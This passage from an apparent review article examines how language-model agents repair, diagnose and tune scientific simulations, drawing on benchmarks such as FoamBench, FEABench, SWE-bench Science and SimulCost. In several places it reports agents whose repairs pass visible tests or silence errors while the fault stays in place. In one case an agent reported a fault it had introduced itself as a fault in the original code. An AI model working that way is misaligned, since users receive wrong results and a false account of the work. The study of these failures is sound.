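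Comparisons with specialised systems are less reliable. Shi and Zhang compare their 96.4% with the 88.2% published for Foam-Agent in *Foam-Agent 2.0* (Yue, Somasekharan and colleagues, 2025). That figure counts every case that ran, whether or not the fields were accurate. When Somasekharan and colleagues checked the fields, Foam-Agent with the same model passed only 33.6% of cases.

On the stricter measure, the newer agent's lead is therefore far larger than Shi and Zhang suggest. It is unclear how much of that lead comes from the simpler harness, because Foam-Agent used the much older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Shi and Zhang did not rerun it with a newer model, and they acknowledge that part of the gap may come from the models. Their results also show how much the choice of model and harness matters. The weakest of their four combinations, opencode with Qwen3.5-Plus, passed 85 cases.

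### More finished runs, fewer accurate ones

A cleaner way to measure repair's effect is to remove repair and keep everything else the same. Somasekharan and colleagues did this with Foam-Agent by switching off its reviewer while the system kept access to similar tutorials.

| Model | Finished, no reviewer | Finished, with reviewer | Accurate, no reviewer | Accurate, with reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
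| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.3% | 83.6% | 20.0% | 33.6% |
| GPT-4o | 45.5% | 59.1% | 25.5% | 28.2% |
| o3-mini | 43.6% | 57.3% | 25.5% | 26.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 18.2% | 51.8% | 9.1% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.1% | 18.2% | 13.6% | 13.6% |

For four of the five models, the reviewer raised the share of finished runs by much more than the share of accurate ones. Without the reviewer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished 41 runs, of which 22, or just over half, were accurate. With the reviewer, 51 more runs finished but only 15 more were accurate, which is less than a third. The additional runs may have been harder cases. Some repairs could also have removed the error message and left the underlying mistake in place.

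Repair also depended heavily on the files the agent started from. When Somasekharan and colleagues kept the reviewer but removed the tutorials, the share of runs that finished fell from 57.3% to 0.9% with o3-mini and from 83.6% to 47.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A weak model that starts from a poor set of files may never get close enough to a working case for the error messages to help.

All of these models are old. With a newer one, Shi and Zhang got 96.4% of the same cases to finish with accurate results. But a gap between finishing and being accurate remains in some of their configurations, where the success rate on FoamBench differed by roughly 20 points depending on whether a language model judged the execution or a numerical check compared the fields.

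### FEABench: code that runs without solving the problem

The newer agents did far worse on FEABench (Mudur, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 15 problems for the commercial finite-element package COMSOL. A typical problem is to find the temperature at one point in a heated cylinder. The answer must be within 10% of the correct value, and the limit here applies to the error itself, not its square.

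In Shi and Zhang's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each solved five of the 15 problems (33.3%), and the other two models solved three. Shi and Zhang also list 33.3% as the result of the original specialised agent, but this conflicts with the April 2025 version of Mudur and colleagues' paper, in which their COMSOL agent met the 10% criterion on only one problem. If the 33.3% figure were correct, newer models would have brought no improvement.

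Even that one was a coincidence, because the agent's program exported 20 °C, which is COMSOL's default temperature. The correct temperature was 18.3 °C, so the error was 9.3%, just inside the limit. Mudur and colleagues treat the value as a sign that the agent had not solved the problem.

Their agent generated 20 programs for each problem, then spent 20 rounds repairing the best ones using COMSOL's response to every line of code. COMSOL accepted 88% of the lines, compared with 62% for a single attempt by the same model with the same reference material, but the number of problems answered to within 10% stayed at one. A program can consist almost entirely of valid commands and still lack a boundary condition or export the wrong quantity.

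Mudur and colleagues also let a general coding agent solve the problems in Python. Getting the code to run was no longer an obstacle. The agent produced a relevant answer for 11 problems, but only four were within 10% of the correct value. Without COMSOL's tested physics modules, the agent had to write the equations itself, and its results were often not precise enough.

Shi and Zhang did not vary the number of repair rounds on FEABench, so the cause of the ten remaining failures is unknown. The set is also so small that one problem changes the success rate by 6.7 percentage points.

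### Which failures remain

Shi and Zhang sort the failures that reflect on the agent's competence into four types:

- **Divergence or wrong fields.** The agent completed the case, but the solution grew without bound, the fields were wrong or the result missed the benchmark's criterion for some other reason. This was the most common type.
- **Running out of turns.** The agent was still trying fixes when it reached its limit on calls.
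- **Over-trusting the tutorial.** The agent copied every setting and missed a boundary condition that the user's description implied.
- **Lack of solver knowledge.** The agent did not understand the configuration choices that the solver required.

No counts are given for the failure types. The most common type includes both runs that diverge, which leaves a trace in the log, and runs that finish with wrong fields but leave no trace. Over-trusting the tutorial is also hard to notice, because the copied settings are valid and the tutorial itself runs. An agent that runs out of turns might succeed with more turns, but only if its repairs were making progress.

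Xiao and colleagues saw a similar divide in their February 2026 assessment of coding agents on FoamBench-Advanced. One run stopped because the agent had specified an unsupported type of gas mixture. OpenFOAM printed the rejected name and the supported option, and the agent switched to it. Errors like this, along with missing files and faulty syntax, were the easiest to repair.

Xiao and colleagues tested an agent using the model MiniMax-M2.1 on nine tasks close to existing tutorials. With a general prompt, it completed only four. It could often correct basic errors from the log but had trouble choosing settings that kept the run stable until the end time. When instructed to start from a tutorial, it completed all nine, and seven had an NMSE below 10%. They ran each task once.

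The agent also missed errors that produced no message. On four tasks with an obstacle in the flow, MiniMax-M2.1 twice built a grid without the obstacle. In a third case, it reused a tutorial's grid without moving the cylinder to the requested position. A solver can run normally on such a grid, because an empty channel is also a valid problem. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, built usable grids for all four tasks and ran them to the end. The improvement came from avoiding the mistake, which would not have shown up in the log.

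Cases whose physics leaves little margin for numerical error were harder. In preliminary attempts at high-speed combustion, the agent often caused crashes or divergence and could not reliably find a stable configuration by editing files in response to the log. Xiao and colleagues expect the agent to need further development for three-dimensional and industrial cases too, but they did not measure its performance on them.

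### Repair with better information

If the log does not contain the answer, the harness can supply more evidence. In *PhyNiKCE*, Fan, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding fixed rules to an existing OpenFOAM agent. Their system sorts the tutorials by solver, turbulence model and whether the flow is compressible. When the agent writes or repairs a file, the rules select examples that are physically compatible with the case. They also take the parameters that each boundary condition requires from OpenFOAM's source code.

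If the log shows a problem with "div(phi,epsilon)", the term that describes how the flow carries turbulent dissipation, PhyNiKCE looks up that exact term. It gives the agent several settings that have worked in tutorials, starting with those for the same solver and turbulence model. A search for the whole section on numerical schemes would return settings for many unrelated terms.

Fan and colleagues tested three versions on flow around an airfoil and through a nozzle, running each version 100 times. All three used the same Gemini 2.5 models and allowed up to 30 repair rounds. The researchers counted a result as accurate if it was physically valid and matched the specifications in the published study it was meant to reproduce.

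| Version | Accurate runs |
|---|---|
| No symbolic rules | 26% |
| Rules for the initial set-up only | 40% |
| Rules for set-up and repair | 51% |

The last step is the most useful for judging repair because it gave the agent's existing repair loop better information, which added 11 points. Using the rules for the initial set-up added 14 points. The average number of repair rounds fell from 22.1 without the rules to 9.1 with all of them. Compressible flows remained harder, with 40% of runs accurate against 62% for incompressible flows. Fan and colleagues attribute this partly to the smaller number of compressible tutorials.

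They also sorted the configuration errors that the agents repaired into four types. The figures below cover only runs that ended with an accurate result, and the shares for numerical schemes were calculated by subtracting the other three types from the total.

| Type of repaired error | No rules | All rules |
|---|---|---|
| Initial and boundary conditions | 49.2% | 30.3% |
| File format | 11.1% | 5.0% |
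| Settings for solving the algebraic equations | 14.3% | 45.5% |
| Numerical schemes | 25.4% | 19.2% |

Fan and colleagues interpret the shift as progress because, with fewer basic mistakes in the way, the agent reached the numerical problems and solved them. That is plausible, but the figures are shares of repaired errors, so they don't show how many errors of each type the agent failed to fix. The rules might also have led to more faulty solver settings in the first place.

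The full system's failures are easier to interpret. In 7% of all runs, the agent used up its 30 rounds. In 32%, the solution diverged or became unphysical after the agent had stopped watching for errors. Fan and colleagues found these failures the hardest to trace to a cause. In the remaining 10%, the run finished but solved the wrong problem, for example with the airfoil at 0° to the flow when the user had asked for 10°. The rules could not catch this error because they checked only whether the settings were compatible with each other, and the settings for an airfoil at 0° are.

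Repair works most reliably on errors that stop the run near the mistake, such as missing files, invalid keywords and mismatched settings. It can also fix some numerical instabilities, especially if the agent has a suitable example to work from. There is little evidence that it corrects errors in the geometry or the physical problem that the solver accepts. More rounds of repair are unlikely to help with these unless the agent gets new evidence that the result is wrong.

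## Why do agents misdiagnose failures?

An agent can get a failed run to finish without finding out why it failed. If it misdiagnoses the cause, its repair may treat a symptom or change the problem being solved. Misdiagnosis is easy because different faults can produce the same output, as in a calculation of heat spreading along a rod.

### One blow-up, four repairs

The rod has length 1 and a diffusivity α of 1, which sets how fast heat spreads. The grid spacing Δx is 0.01 and the time step Δt is 0.0001. An explicit method computes each new temperature directly from the old ones:

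new uⱼ = uⱼ + r (uⱼ₊₁ − 2uⱼ + uⱼ₋₁), with r = α Δt / Δx².

Here r is 0.0001 / 0.0001 = 1. In the shortest wave that fits on the grid, the temperature alternates between +1 and −1 from point to point. At a point with +1, both neighbours are at −1, so the bracket equals −4 and the new temperature is 1 − 4r. With r = 1, that is −3, so the wave triples in size and changes sign at every step. The wave grows whenever r is greater than 1/2.

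Rounding leaves a trace of this wave in even the smoothest starting temperature. A trace of 10⁻¹⁶ grows to about 1 within 34 steps. After about 680 steps it exceeds the largest number the computer can store, and the output soon fills with NaN ("not a number"). SwarmFoam's first-error rule helps little when the error appears so late.

At least four changes stop the blow-up:

| Change | New r | Consequence |
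|---|---|---|
| Shorten the time step to 0.00004 | 0.4 | The run needs 2.5 times as many steps |
| Widen the grid spacing to 0.02 | 0.25 | The spatial error is about four times as large |
| Switch to an implicit method | 1 | Any step is stable, but each one requires solving a system of equations |
| Lower the diffusivity to 0.4 | 0.4 | The rod is now made of a different material |

All four changes give smooth, plausible temperatures. The first three solve the original problem, so the choice between them depends on accuracy and the amount of computation. The fourth changes the problem by lowering the diffusivity. If the rod starts with the temperature sin(πx) and its ends stay at zero, the exact peak at time 0.1 is 0.37 with the original diffusivity and 0.67 with the lower one. An agent can't tell from the log of the failed run which change is right.

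A sign error could also cause the blow-up. If the programmer typed a minus sign in front of r instead of a plus, the shortest wave grows by a factor of 1 + 4r = 5 at each step, and this run ends in NaN too. Shortening the time step to 0.00004 doesn't help, because the wave still grows by a factor of 2.6 per step. An agent that blames the time step could keep shortening it for many rounds.

The agent can quickly tell the two faults apart by printing the temperature at one point for the first few dozen steps. The values alternate in sign as they grow if the time step is too long, but not if the sign in the code is wrong. An ordinary log doesn't contain these values, so the agent has to think of printing them.

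In flow solvers, the same symptom can also have several possible causes. Somasekharan and colleagues trace numerical instability and NaN values in OpenFOAM runs to the numerical schemes, the time step or the discretisation.

Some harnesses assign one repair to each symptom in advance. *AutoMOOSE* (2026) describes an agent for phase-field simulations, which model how the boundaries between crystal grains move. For NaN values, its diagnosis prompt prescribes checking that two material properties are positive. For failed convergence, it prescribes loosening a tolerance from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶, which leaves the cause in place. The agent must ask the user if it doesn't recognise the failure or rates its confidence below 0.7, but a confident misdiagnosis would not trigger this rule. In practice, AutoMOOSE applies automatic recovery only to runs that diverge because of the time step.

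A harness can also forbid repairs that change the problem. *RestoreBench* (Mansutti, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) did this for power-flow calculations, which find the voltages in an electricity grid. Agents had to make a failed calculation converge by adjusting generator voltages, transformers and shunts (devices that supply or absorb reactive power, the part of AC power that supports the voltage). They could not reduce the demand, which would have changed the problem just as lowering the diffusivity would.

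A failed power-flow calculation gives the agent no valid voltages to reason from, so the harness provides a different measure, called "overstress". It scales down all the loads until the calculation converges at some fraction λ of full load, then computes the overstress as 1/λ − 1. A grid that converges at 80% of full load has an overstress of 0.25. The agent can try an action and see whether the overstress falls. Agents with such feedback generally succeeded more often than a model that had to choose all its actions in advance.

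Every case in RestoreBench fails for the same reason, a shortage of reactive power. Mansutti and colleagues confirmed this by lifting the generators' reactive limits and checking that each case then converged. The benchmark therefore tests how well agents find a remedy, not whether they can tell this shortage from another cause, such as a typing error in the grid data.

### Right verdict, wrong cause

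An agent may notice that a result is wrong but blame the wrong part of the program. In *Solver to System*, Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They collected 32 short Python solvers for heat, waves and fluid flow, then planted faults in a copy of each, such as a reversed sign or an extra term. The faulty programs still ran. An agent first judged each program by reading it, and could then take up to six actions to run altered versions or analyse the output.

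Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025, often gave the right verdict for the wrong reason. Even with extended reasoning, it missed every planted fault in 31% of the programs it correctly called invalid, and it made false statements about the code in 21%. In one case, with reasoning switched off, it found NaN values in a solver for Burgers' equation, a simple model of shock waves. It blamed the shock-speed formula, which was correct; the actual fault was a reversed sign in the line that computes the rate of change. An agent acting on that diagnosis would have rewritten the correct formula and left the sign error in place.

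The newer Gemini 3.7 Flash found the reversed sign just by reading the code. It named at least one real fault in every program it correctly rejected, and with high reasoning it made false statements about only 3.2% of them. Another language model graded these explanations. A human expert checked 20 of them and agreed with the grader on 19 about whether the explanation named a real fault.

This is a large improvement, but the original programs averaged only 58 lines. Models can also find some faults in much longer code. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Floating-Point Error Classification* (2026), all three Gemini models tested found a NaN planted in LULESH, a hydrodynamics program that filled a prompt of about 60,000 tokens. That fault was visible in the text because the planted line divides zero by zero whatever the input. In the heat example, every line is correct, and the fault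 lies in the relation between three numbers.

Berman and colleagues also found several ways that evidence misleads a model. When they replaced the comments in the code with comments from a solver for a different equation, Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning accepted only 25% of the valid programs, even after running them. In a separate test, eight open-weight models compared a solver's code with its equations, a description and its numerical output. When the code was faulty, the models identified the correct output as the faulty part in 21% of cases.

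Agents sometimes create misleading evidence themselves. In preliminary runs by Berman and colleagues, a model introduced a fault while rewriting a solver and then reported it as a fault in the original. The researchers changed the harness to show the agent the original code again before it gives its final answer. Repairs can also mislead an agent, because a correction may break a working part of the input and cause the next error message. *Reliability by Architecture* (2026) lists such corrections among the recurring failures of simulation agents.

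In other cases, the agent has the right evidence but doesn't use it. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) analysed 5,000 investigations in which agents looked for the causes of faults in microservices, the small cooperating programs behind many online services. In failed investigations, agents more often strayed from the affected microservices or left decisive evidence unused. The pattern of mistakes depended more on the harness than on the model, so a better model may not be the only remedy.

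### Repairing what the tests show

A repair can also remove a symptom in the case the agent sees but leave the fault in other cases. *SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 119 repair tasks from 98 scientific software projects. The agent receives the code, a description of the problem and some public tests. After it submits a repair, private tests check the same scientific principle under other conditions, such as a different scale, boundary or order of coordinates. The agent solves the task only if its repair passes every private test.

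DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed all the public tests but solved only 50 of the 119 tasks. The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, scored 96.6% on the public tests and solved 57 tasks.

Xu and colleagues assigned each failed repair to one of four mechanisms:

- **Science:** the repair rests on a wrong or incomplete scientific idea.
- **Surface:** the repair addresses the visible symptom or the public score without tracing the failure to its source.
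- **Coverage:** the repair is plausible where the agent made it, but other parts of the program still don't fit.
- **Generalisation:** the repair works for the observed case but not for others that follow the same principle.

| Model | Tasks solved | Science | Surface | Coverage | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57 | 24 | 2 | 21 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50 | 15 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
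| GPT-5.6-sol | 48 | 18 | 13 | 21 | 19 |
| Kimi-K3 | 42 | 20 | 14 | 22 | 21 |
| GLM-5.2 | 38 | 20 | 14 | 24 | 23 |
| Nex N2 | 29 | 31 | 14 | 23 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 28 | 23 | 14 | 48 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 17 | 26 | 15 | 33 | 28 |
| All eight | 309 | 177 | 98 | 211 | 153 |

Claude Opus 5 had four more failures, which came from runtime or evaluation problems.

Surface repair is the least common of the four mechanisms, with 98 of 639 failures (15%), only two of them by Claude Opus 5. But each failure counts under only one mechanism, and nearly all the repairs passed the public tests, so many repairs in the other three columns must also have removed the visible symptom and left part of the fault.

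One task concerns LSODA, a SciPy solver for differential equations that can also locate events, such as a quantity crossing zero. To find when an event occurs between two steps, the solver has to interpolate from its last successful step, but the faulty version used a candidate for the next step. A repair that only corrected the event time in the reported example would leave the interpolation wrong everywhere else. In another task, from a package for magnetic resonance spectroscopy, the sign of a signal needs correcting in every part of the program that handles it, so changing one file reader isn't enough.

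Finding the cause is only part of the difficulty. All eight agents solved a larger share of the tasks that start from an unexplained anomaly than of those built from a known bug (65% and 38% for Claude Opus 5). The two sets of tasks also differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't show that hiding the cause makes a repair easier.

Extra scientific background did not reliably help either. On 91 tasks where Xu and colleagues could add or remove it, GPT-5.6-sol solved 33 without the background and 29 with it, while DeepSeek-V4-flash solved 15 without it and 21 with it. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. In some cases, GPT-5.6-sol seemed to settle too early on the explanation it had received, much as Shi and Zhang's agents trusted tutorials too much.

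### When a calculation converges on the wrong state

A quantum chemistry calculation can converge to a state other than the intended one. *Can AI Agents Reliably Optimize Computational Chemistry Codes?* (2026) found that self-consistent field calculations can reach different solutions depending on the path they take. Comparing the solutions' energies isn't enough to choose the right one, because the lowest-energy solution isn't necessarily the most physical.

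The choice is harder still in multireference calculations, which describe molecules whose electrons do not fit a single arrangement. The user has to select an active space, a small set of electrons and orbitals that the program treats in full detail, and decide how many electronic states to compute together. In *Can Autonomous LLM Agents Execute Multireference Quantum Chemistry Calculations?*, Lee and Rondinelli (2026) left these decisions to an agent based on Claude Opus 5, which ran the program ORCA on 84 molecules without human help. They compared its results with 558 reference values for excitation energy, the energy needed to raise a molecule to a higher electronic state while its atoms stay in place.

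One version of the agent had the ORCA manual and a database of published calculations. Another also had a "decision ladder", a list of rules that the agent works through in order:

| Rule | What has gone wrong | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| A | The job failed on the computing cluster | Resolves the scheduler, time-limit or file problem |
| B | The initial self-consistent field calculation did not converge | Changes the starting guess or the convergence aids |
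| C | The multireference calculation did not converge | Checks the orbitals, the active space and the set of states |
| D | The calculation converged on the wrong electronic state | Swaps orbitals and runs it again |
| E | The active space or the set of states is too small | Enlarges it and checks the new orbitals |
| F | The result strongly disagrees with the literature | Investigates the discrepancy |
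| G | The calculation mishandles very diffuse (Rydberg) states | Looks for diffuse orbitals and adds them |
| H | Nothing: all checks passed | Accepts the result |

The order matters because there is no point in interpreting the chemistry of a job that ran out of time. *Cloudra* (2026), a system that explores chemical reactions, similarly separates execution errors from failed convergence and from problems with the physical evidence.

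Rule D covers a fault that produces no error message. While the solver optimises the orbitals, it can gradually replace an important orbital in the active space with another. The number of orbitals stays the same and the calculation converges, but to a different state. The agent has to check how many electrons each orbital holds and which atoms it belongs to in order to notice the swap.

The instructions are also meant to prevent repeated misdiagnosis. If the same failure recurs, the agent must treat it as evidence that its last fix was wrong, and may not conclude that the molecule is too difficult. It can give up only after it has used all its attempts and tried every distinct action.

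With the ladder, the number of excitation energies that the researchers could match to the reference rose from 139 (24.9%) to 246 (44.1%), and the average error fell from 0.373 to 0.339 eV. But on the 109 energies that both versions found, the average error was slightly higher with the ladder (0.268 eV) than without it (0.242 eV).

The gains were largest where a rule addressed a specific weakness. The agent found 57 of 124 Rydberg excitations with the ladder and 6 without it, which fits the purpose of Rule G. It also found 14 of 30 excitations that move two electrons at once, up from 0. Results for transition-metal compounds, which have many states with similar energies, barely improved, from 9 to 10 out of 48. The agent ran 576 calculations with the ladder and 131 without it, so some of the gain may come from making more attempts.

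These error averages exclude any state that the researchers could not identify with certainty. A calculation that reached the wrong state therefore usually counts as missing, not as a large error. Lee and Rondinelli attribute most of the failures to wrong or ambiguous states, so the missing results matter more than the average error.

In a third test, the agent received the published settings and had to reproduce the reference results. It reproduced 378 energies (67.7%) with an average error of 0.023 eV. Part of the remaining error arose because the agent didn't use information it had. ORCA weights the states differently from the program behind the reference data. The ladder documents this difference, but the agent overlooked it for 56 states, which had an average error of 0.045 eV. The average error was 0.008 eV for the 22 states where the agent corrected the weights.

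Agents do better when the physics provides a clear test. A transition state, the highest point on the easiest path between two molecules, should have exactly one imaginary vibrational frequency. *El Agente Quntur* (2026) describes a calculation that converged on a point with two imaginary frequencies, and the agent removed the extra one. When another calculation ruled out one of the agent's two proposed reaction paths, the agent dropped that path and explored a mechanism with a different electron spin. These two cases show that an agent can revise a diagnosis, but not how often it does.

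### When the result contradicts the literature

Rule F is the most debatable part of the ladder. A strong disagreement with published work often means that the agent has made a mistake, but it can also mean that the published value is wrong or that the new molecule really is different. A real difference is plausible because the agent often compares its result with one for a similar molecule. Organic molecules count as similar if they have the same functional group and the same pattern of alternating bonds.

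Suppose a rule requires an agent to give extra scrutiny to any result that disagrees with the literature. Of 100 calculations, 20 converge on a wrong state, and two others are right where the literature is misleading. If all 22 disagreements trigger the rule, an agent that always sides with the literature will be right 20 times but will discard both new results. The rule also gives no extra scrutiny to a wrong result that happens to agree with the literature.

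Lee and Rondinelli included some protection against this. The agent may overrule the literature if it names what it is overruling, records the decision as an override and gives a reason that someone can check against the same output. If a conflict is too large to explain, the agent must stop and flag the calculation. But it doesn't have to justify abandoning its own result in favour of a published one. A fairer rule would require the agent to identify a specific fault in its calculation before changing it. Lee and Rondinelli tested the ladder only as a whole, so the effect of Rule F on its own is unknown.

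### Testing a diagnosis before acting on it

An agent can also treat its diagnosis as a hypothesis and test it on new cases. Chen and Yin (2026), in *Training Numerical Intelligence via Auto-Diagnosis and Skill Discovery*, built a system that does this for solvers written by language models. It works as follows:

1. The agent writes a solver, which then stays fixed, and runs it on a set of public cases.
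2. It reads papers on numerical methods and turns their claims about symptoms and causes into probes, small programs that measure a property of a run.
3. It applies the probes to a few hundred cases and proposes hypotheses that link a symptom to a numerical condition.
4. It turns each hypothesis into a detector, a fixed test with stated criteria for support and rejection.
5. It runs the detector on public cases that it set aside earlier, and keeps the hypothesis only if it passes on more than 90% of them.
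6. It searches the literature for methods that address the condition, implements and tests them, and passes them to a fresh agent, which writes an improved solver.

For a power grid with 118 nodes, the agent used 1,000 cases for diagnosis, in rounds of 200, and set aside 4,000 for checking. One probe measured the smallest singular value of the solver's matrix, which approaches zero as the equations get closer to having no unique solution. In one round, the solver averaged 5.78 iterations on the 50 cases where this value was at most 0.16, and 5.01 on the other 150. The agent hypothesized that small values and extra iterations were linked, tried nearby thresholds and confirmed the pattern on the cases it had set aside.

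This procedure filters out patterns that appear by chance in a small sample. But it tests whether two things occur together, not whether one causes the other. In a hard case, a third factor could cause both a nearly singular matrix and a high iteration count.

The remedy didn't depend on the diagnosis. One of the new methods reuses the computationally intensive factorisation of the matrix for several corrections. When the agent used this method alone, the average number of factorisations fell from 5.1 to 2.8. The method makes more progress in each iteration but doesn't make the matrix any less singular.

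A second example shows the weakness more clearly. Optimal power flow means finding the cheapest way to generate electricity within a grid's limits, and a solver written by Qwen3.8-2.4T failed on most cases. The detector predicted failure for any run that solved its main linear system 27 times or fewer. On held-out cases, it flagged 833 runs, and 832 of them had failed. Only 4 of the other 167 failed. The count is this low largely because the solver gave up early, so the detector identifies failed runs accurately but doesn't explain why they failed.

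The details of the runs provided the explanation. One part of the residual stayed near 3,719, the size of the cost function's gradient at the start. The solver was hardly moving, and a rule in its code ended the run after 13 iterations without enough progress. The agent applied a remedy it found in a 2006 paper, rescaling the cost function and measuring progress in a way that made the different quantities comparable. The share of cases solved rose from 14.4% to 98.4%.

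### What the 71-fold gain is worth

Chen and Yin's headline result is a 71-fold reduction in error for Qwen3.8 on GOC-500, a larger power grid. This is the largest gain in their power-flow tests but far from the most useful. Each entry below gives the original solver's value, then the improved solver's, on cases the agents had not seen.

| Task and measure | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen3.8-2.4T |
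|---|---|---|---|
| Power flow, GOC-500: mean residual | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ → 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ → 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ → 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Power flow, IEEE-118: mean residual | 9.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ → 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ → 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ → 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Stiff equations: cases solved, out of 117 | 82 → 106 | 110 → 117 | 115 → 116 |
| Diffusion: operator calls per case | 215 → 71 | 148 → 126 | 87 → 18 |
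| Optimal power flow: cases solved | 97.8% → 99.3% | 78.8% → 81.4% | 14.4% → 98.4% |

The "error" in the power-flow tests is the residual, the largest mismatch in the power-balance equations, and it was already about 10⁻⁹ before the improvement. The solver in RestoreBench accepts a mismatch below 10⁻⁸ MVA, or below 10⁻⁶ MVA on a second attempt. Chen and Yin don't give a unit for the residual. If they scaled it by the usual base of 100 MVA, 10⁻⁹ corresponds to 10⁻⁷ MVA, or a tenth of a volt-ampere in a grid that carries many megawatts. The original residual meets the looser tolerance whether it is in MVA or scaled this way.

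For most purposes, the original solver had already solved the problem. Smaller residuals still help for some uses, and Chen and Yin give the example of an engineer who estimates a sensitivity by subtracting two nearly equal solutions. On the IEEE-118 grid, the same model's residual fell by a factor of only 1.5.

The other tasks give better evidence that the method is useful. Stiff equations mix very fast and very slow changes, which forces many methods to take tiny steps. GPT-5.5's improved solver handled 24 more of the 117 stiff cases. On the diffusion problems, the errors were already tiny, and the main benefit was less computation. For GPT-5.5, operator calls fell by two thirds and running time by more than 60%. Qwen3.8 made the largest practical gain, on optimal power flow, but its original solver was very poor, and most of the failures came from one bad stopping rule.

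To check whether the models could do this without the system, Chen and Yin asked each one to improve its own solver. Across three models and three sets of problems, the error fell in four comparisons and rose in five. Over five rounds of revision on GOC-500, GPT-5.5's solver got worse and then levelled off with a larger error than the original.

This suggests that asking for another revision is a poor substitute for diagnosis. But the full system had both tested diagnoses and several hundred papers, while the self-revising agents had neither, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. Chen and Yin argue that the agents did not fail for lack of knowledge, since the models had probably seen the well-known 2006 paper in training. They did not test this argument with an agent that had the same papers but no diagnosis. Existing benchmarks can't settle the question either, because none yet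 covers the whole process from choosing a method through diagnosis and correction to final verification, according to the survey *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* (2026).

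## How well do agents tune numerical parameters?

Even a solver without faults needs suitable values for parameters such as grid spacing, time step and tolerance. If the values are too loose, the answer is inaccurate, and if they are too strict, the run uses far more computation than necessary. Tuning means finding values that give an accurate enough answer with a reasonable amount of computation.

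### What accuracy costs

Halving the grid spacing in a two-dimensional simulation, such as the lid-driven cavity, takes eight times as much computation if the time step shrinks in proportion. With a second-order method, the error falls to about a quarter. Halving the spacing twice takes 64 times as much computation and leaves about a sixteenth of the error.

Each halving of the grid spacing multiplies the computation by a factor that depends on the method and the number of dimensions. In three dimensions, the factor is 16 if the time step shrinks in proportion to the spacing. The explicit method for heat in a rod needs a time step that shrinks with the square of the spacing, so the factor is eight even in one dimension.

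Real runs follow this pattern only roughly. In one log from *SimulCost* (Cao, Lai and colleagues, 2026), an agent doubled the resolution of a two-dimensional flow simulation five times, and each doubling multiplied the computation by between 4.8 and 8.1. The number of time steps doubled each time, so the variation came from the pressure equation, which needed a different number of iterations on each grid.

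### What SimulCost measures

SimulCost, a benchmark presented at ICML 2026, scores agents on whether they succeed and how much computation their simulations use. It has 12 solvers for fluids, heat, solids and plasmas. For 11 of them, Cao and colleagues measured computation with a formula based on the number of main arithmetic operations, so the result doesn't depend on the computer. The twelfth, EPOCH, is a production plasma code too complex for such a formula, so they timed it on a fixed machine and reported it separately.

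In each task, the agent tunes one parameter while the others stay at reasonable values. The agent gets a single guess in 2,643 tasks and up to ten trials in the other 2,304. After each trial, it sees the total computation used so far and how much the result differs from that of a finer run. Each task has a low, medium or high accuracy requirement. For one gas-flow solver, these allow errors of up to 8%, 2% and 1%.

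The reference comes from a plain scan. For a parameter such as the grid spacing, the scan starts with a coarse value and refines it by a fixed ratio until two successive results agree within the tolerance, a stopping rule with weaknesses of its own. Efficiency compares the agent's cost with the reference:

E = (reference cost / agent's cost) × S,

where S is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails.

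Suppose that doubling the number of cells quadruples the compute, that a run with 100 cells uses 1 unit, and that 800 cells are just enough. The scan runs 100, 200, 400 and 800 cells, which uses 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 units. An agent that tries 200 cells and then jumps to 1,600 uses 4 + 256 = 260 units, so its efficiency is 85/260, or 0.33. An agent that goes straight to 800 cells scores 85/64, or 1.33. A single guess is compared only with the successful run that uses the least compute, here 64 units, so a guess of 1,600 cells scores 64/256, or 0.25.

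In this example, the scan's three coarse runs together use only a third as much compute as its last run, so a plain scan is harder to beat than it might seem.

### First guesses and repeated trials

Cao and colleagues tested five models. The last two columns of this table cover the tasks with repeated trials.

| Model | First guess: solved | Repeated trials: solved | Efficiency when solved | Cost relative to scan, failures included |
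|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.5% | 80.8% | 0.66 | 1.18 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48.5% | 77.1% | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3-70B | 44.8% | 70.6% | 0.43 | 2.89 |
| Qwen3-32B | 46.3% | 67.7% | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.7% | 66.1% | 0.37 | 2.08 |

First guesses succeeded in 45% to 62% of tasks, and repeated trials in 66% to 81%. Repeated trials helped most when the accuracy requirement was high. The success rate for first guesses fell from 64% at the low accuracy requirement to 39% at the high one, while the rate for repeated trials fell only from 73% to 71%.

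The efficiencies mean that agents typically spent 1.5 to 2.7 times as much as the scan, based on geometric means over the tasks they solved. When failed tasks are included, two models spent slightly less than the scan, but some of that money went to tasks they didn't solve.

Cao and colleagues removed every task that the scan could not solve, which favours the scan in the comparison. On the other hand, the compute shown to the agent leaves out the finer run that checks each trial, and in two dimensions that check often takes more compute than the trial itself. A user without a reference solution would have to run the check.

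The results for EPOCH vary much more. With repeated trials, GPT-OSS-120B solved 95.1% of the 273 tasks at an efficiency of 3.53, so it typically used less than a third of the scan's compute. GPT-5 solved 77.7% and used about five times as much compute as the scan. All the EPOCH tasks come from three laser experiments, so they are weak evidence about production codes in general, but they show that an agent can be much more efficient than a scan.

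### Which parameters are hard?

Cao and colleagues sorted the 19 parameters into four groups.

| Group | First guess: solved | Repeated trials: solved | Efficiency, first guess | Efficiency, repeated trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid resolution | 55.5% | 75.7% | 0.28 | 0.62 |
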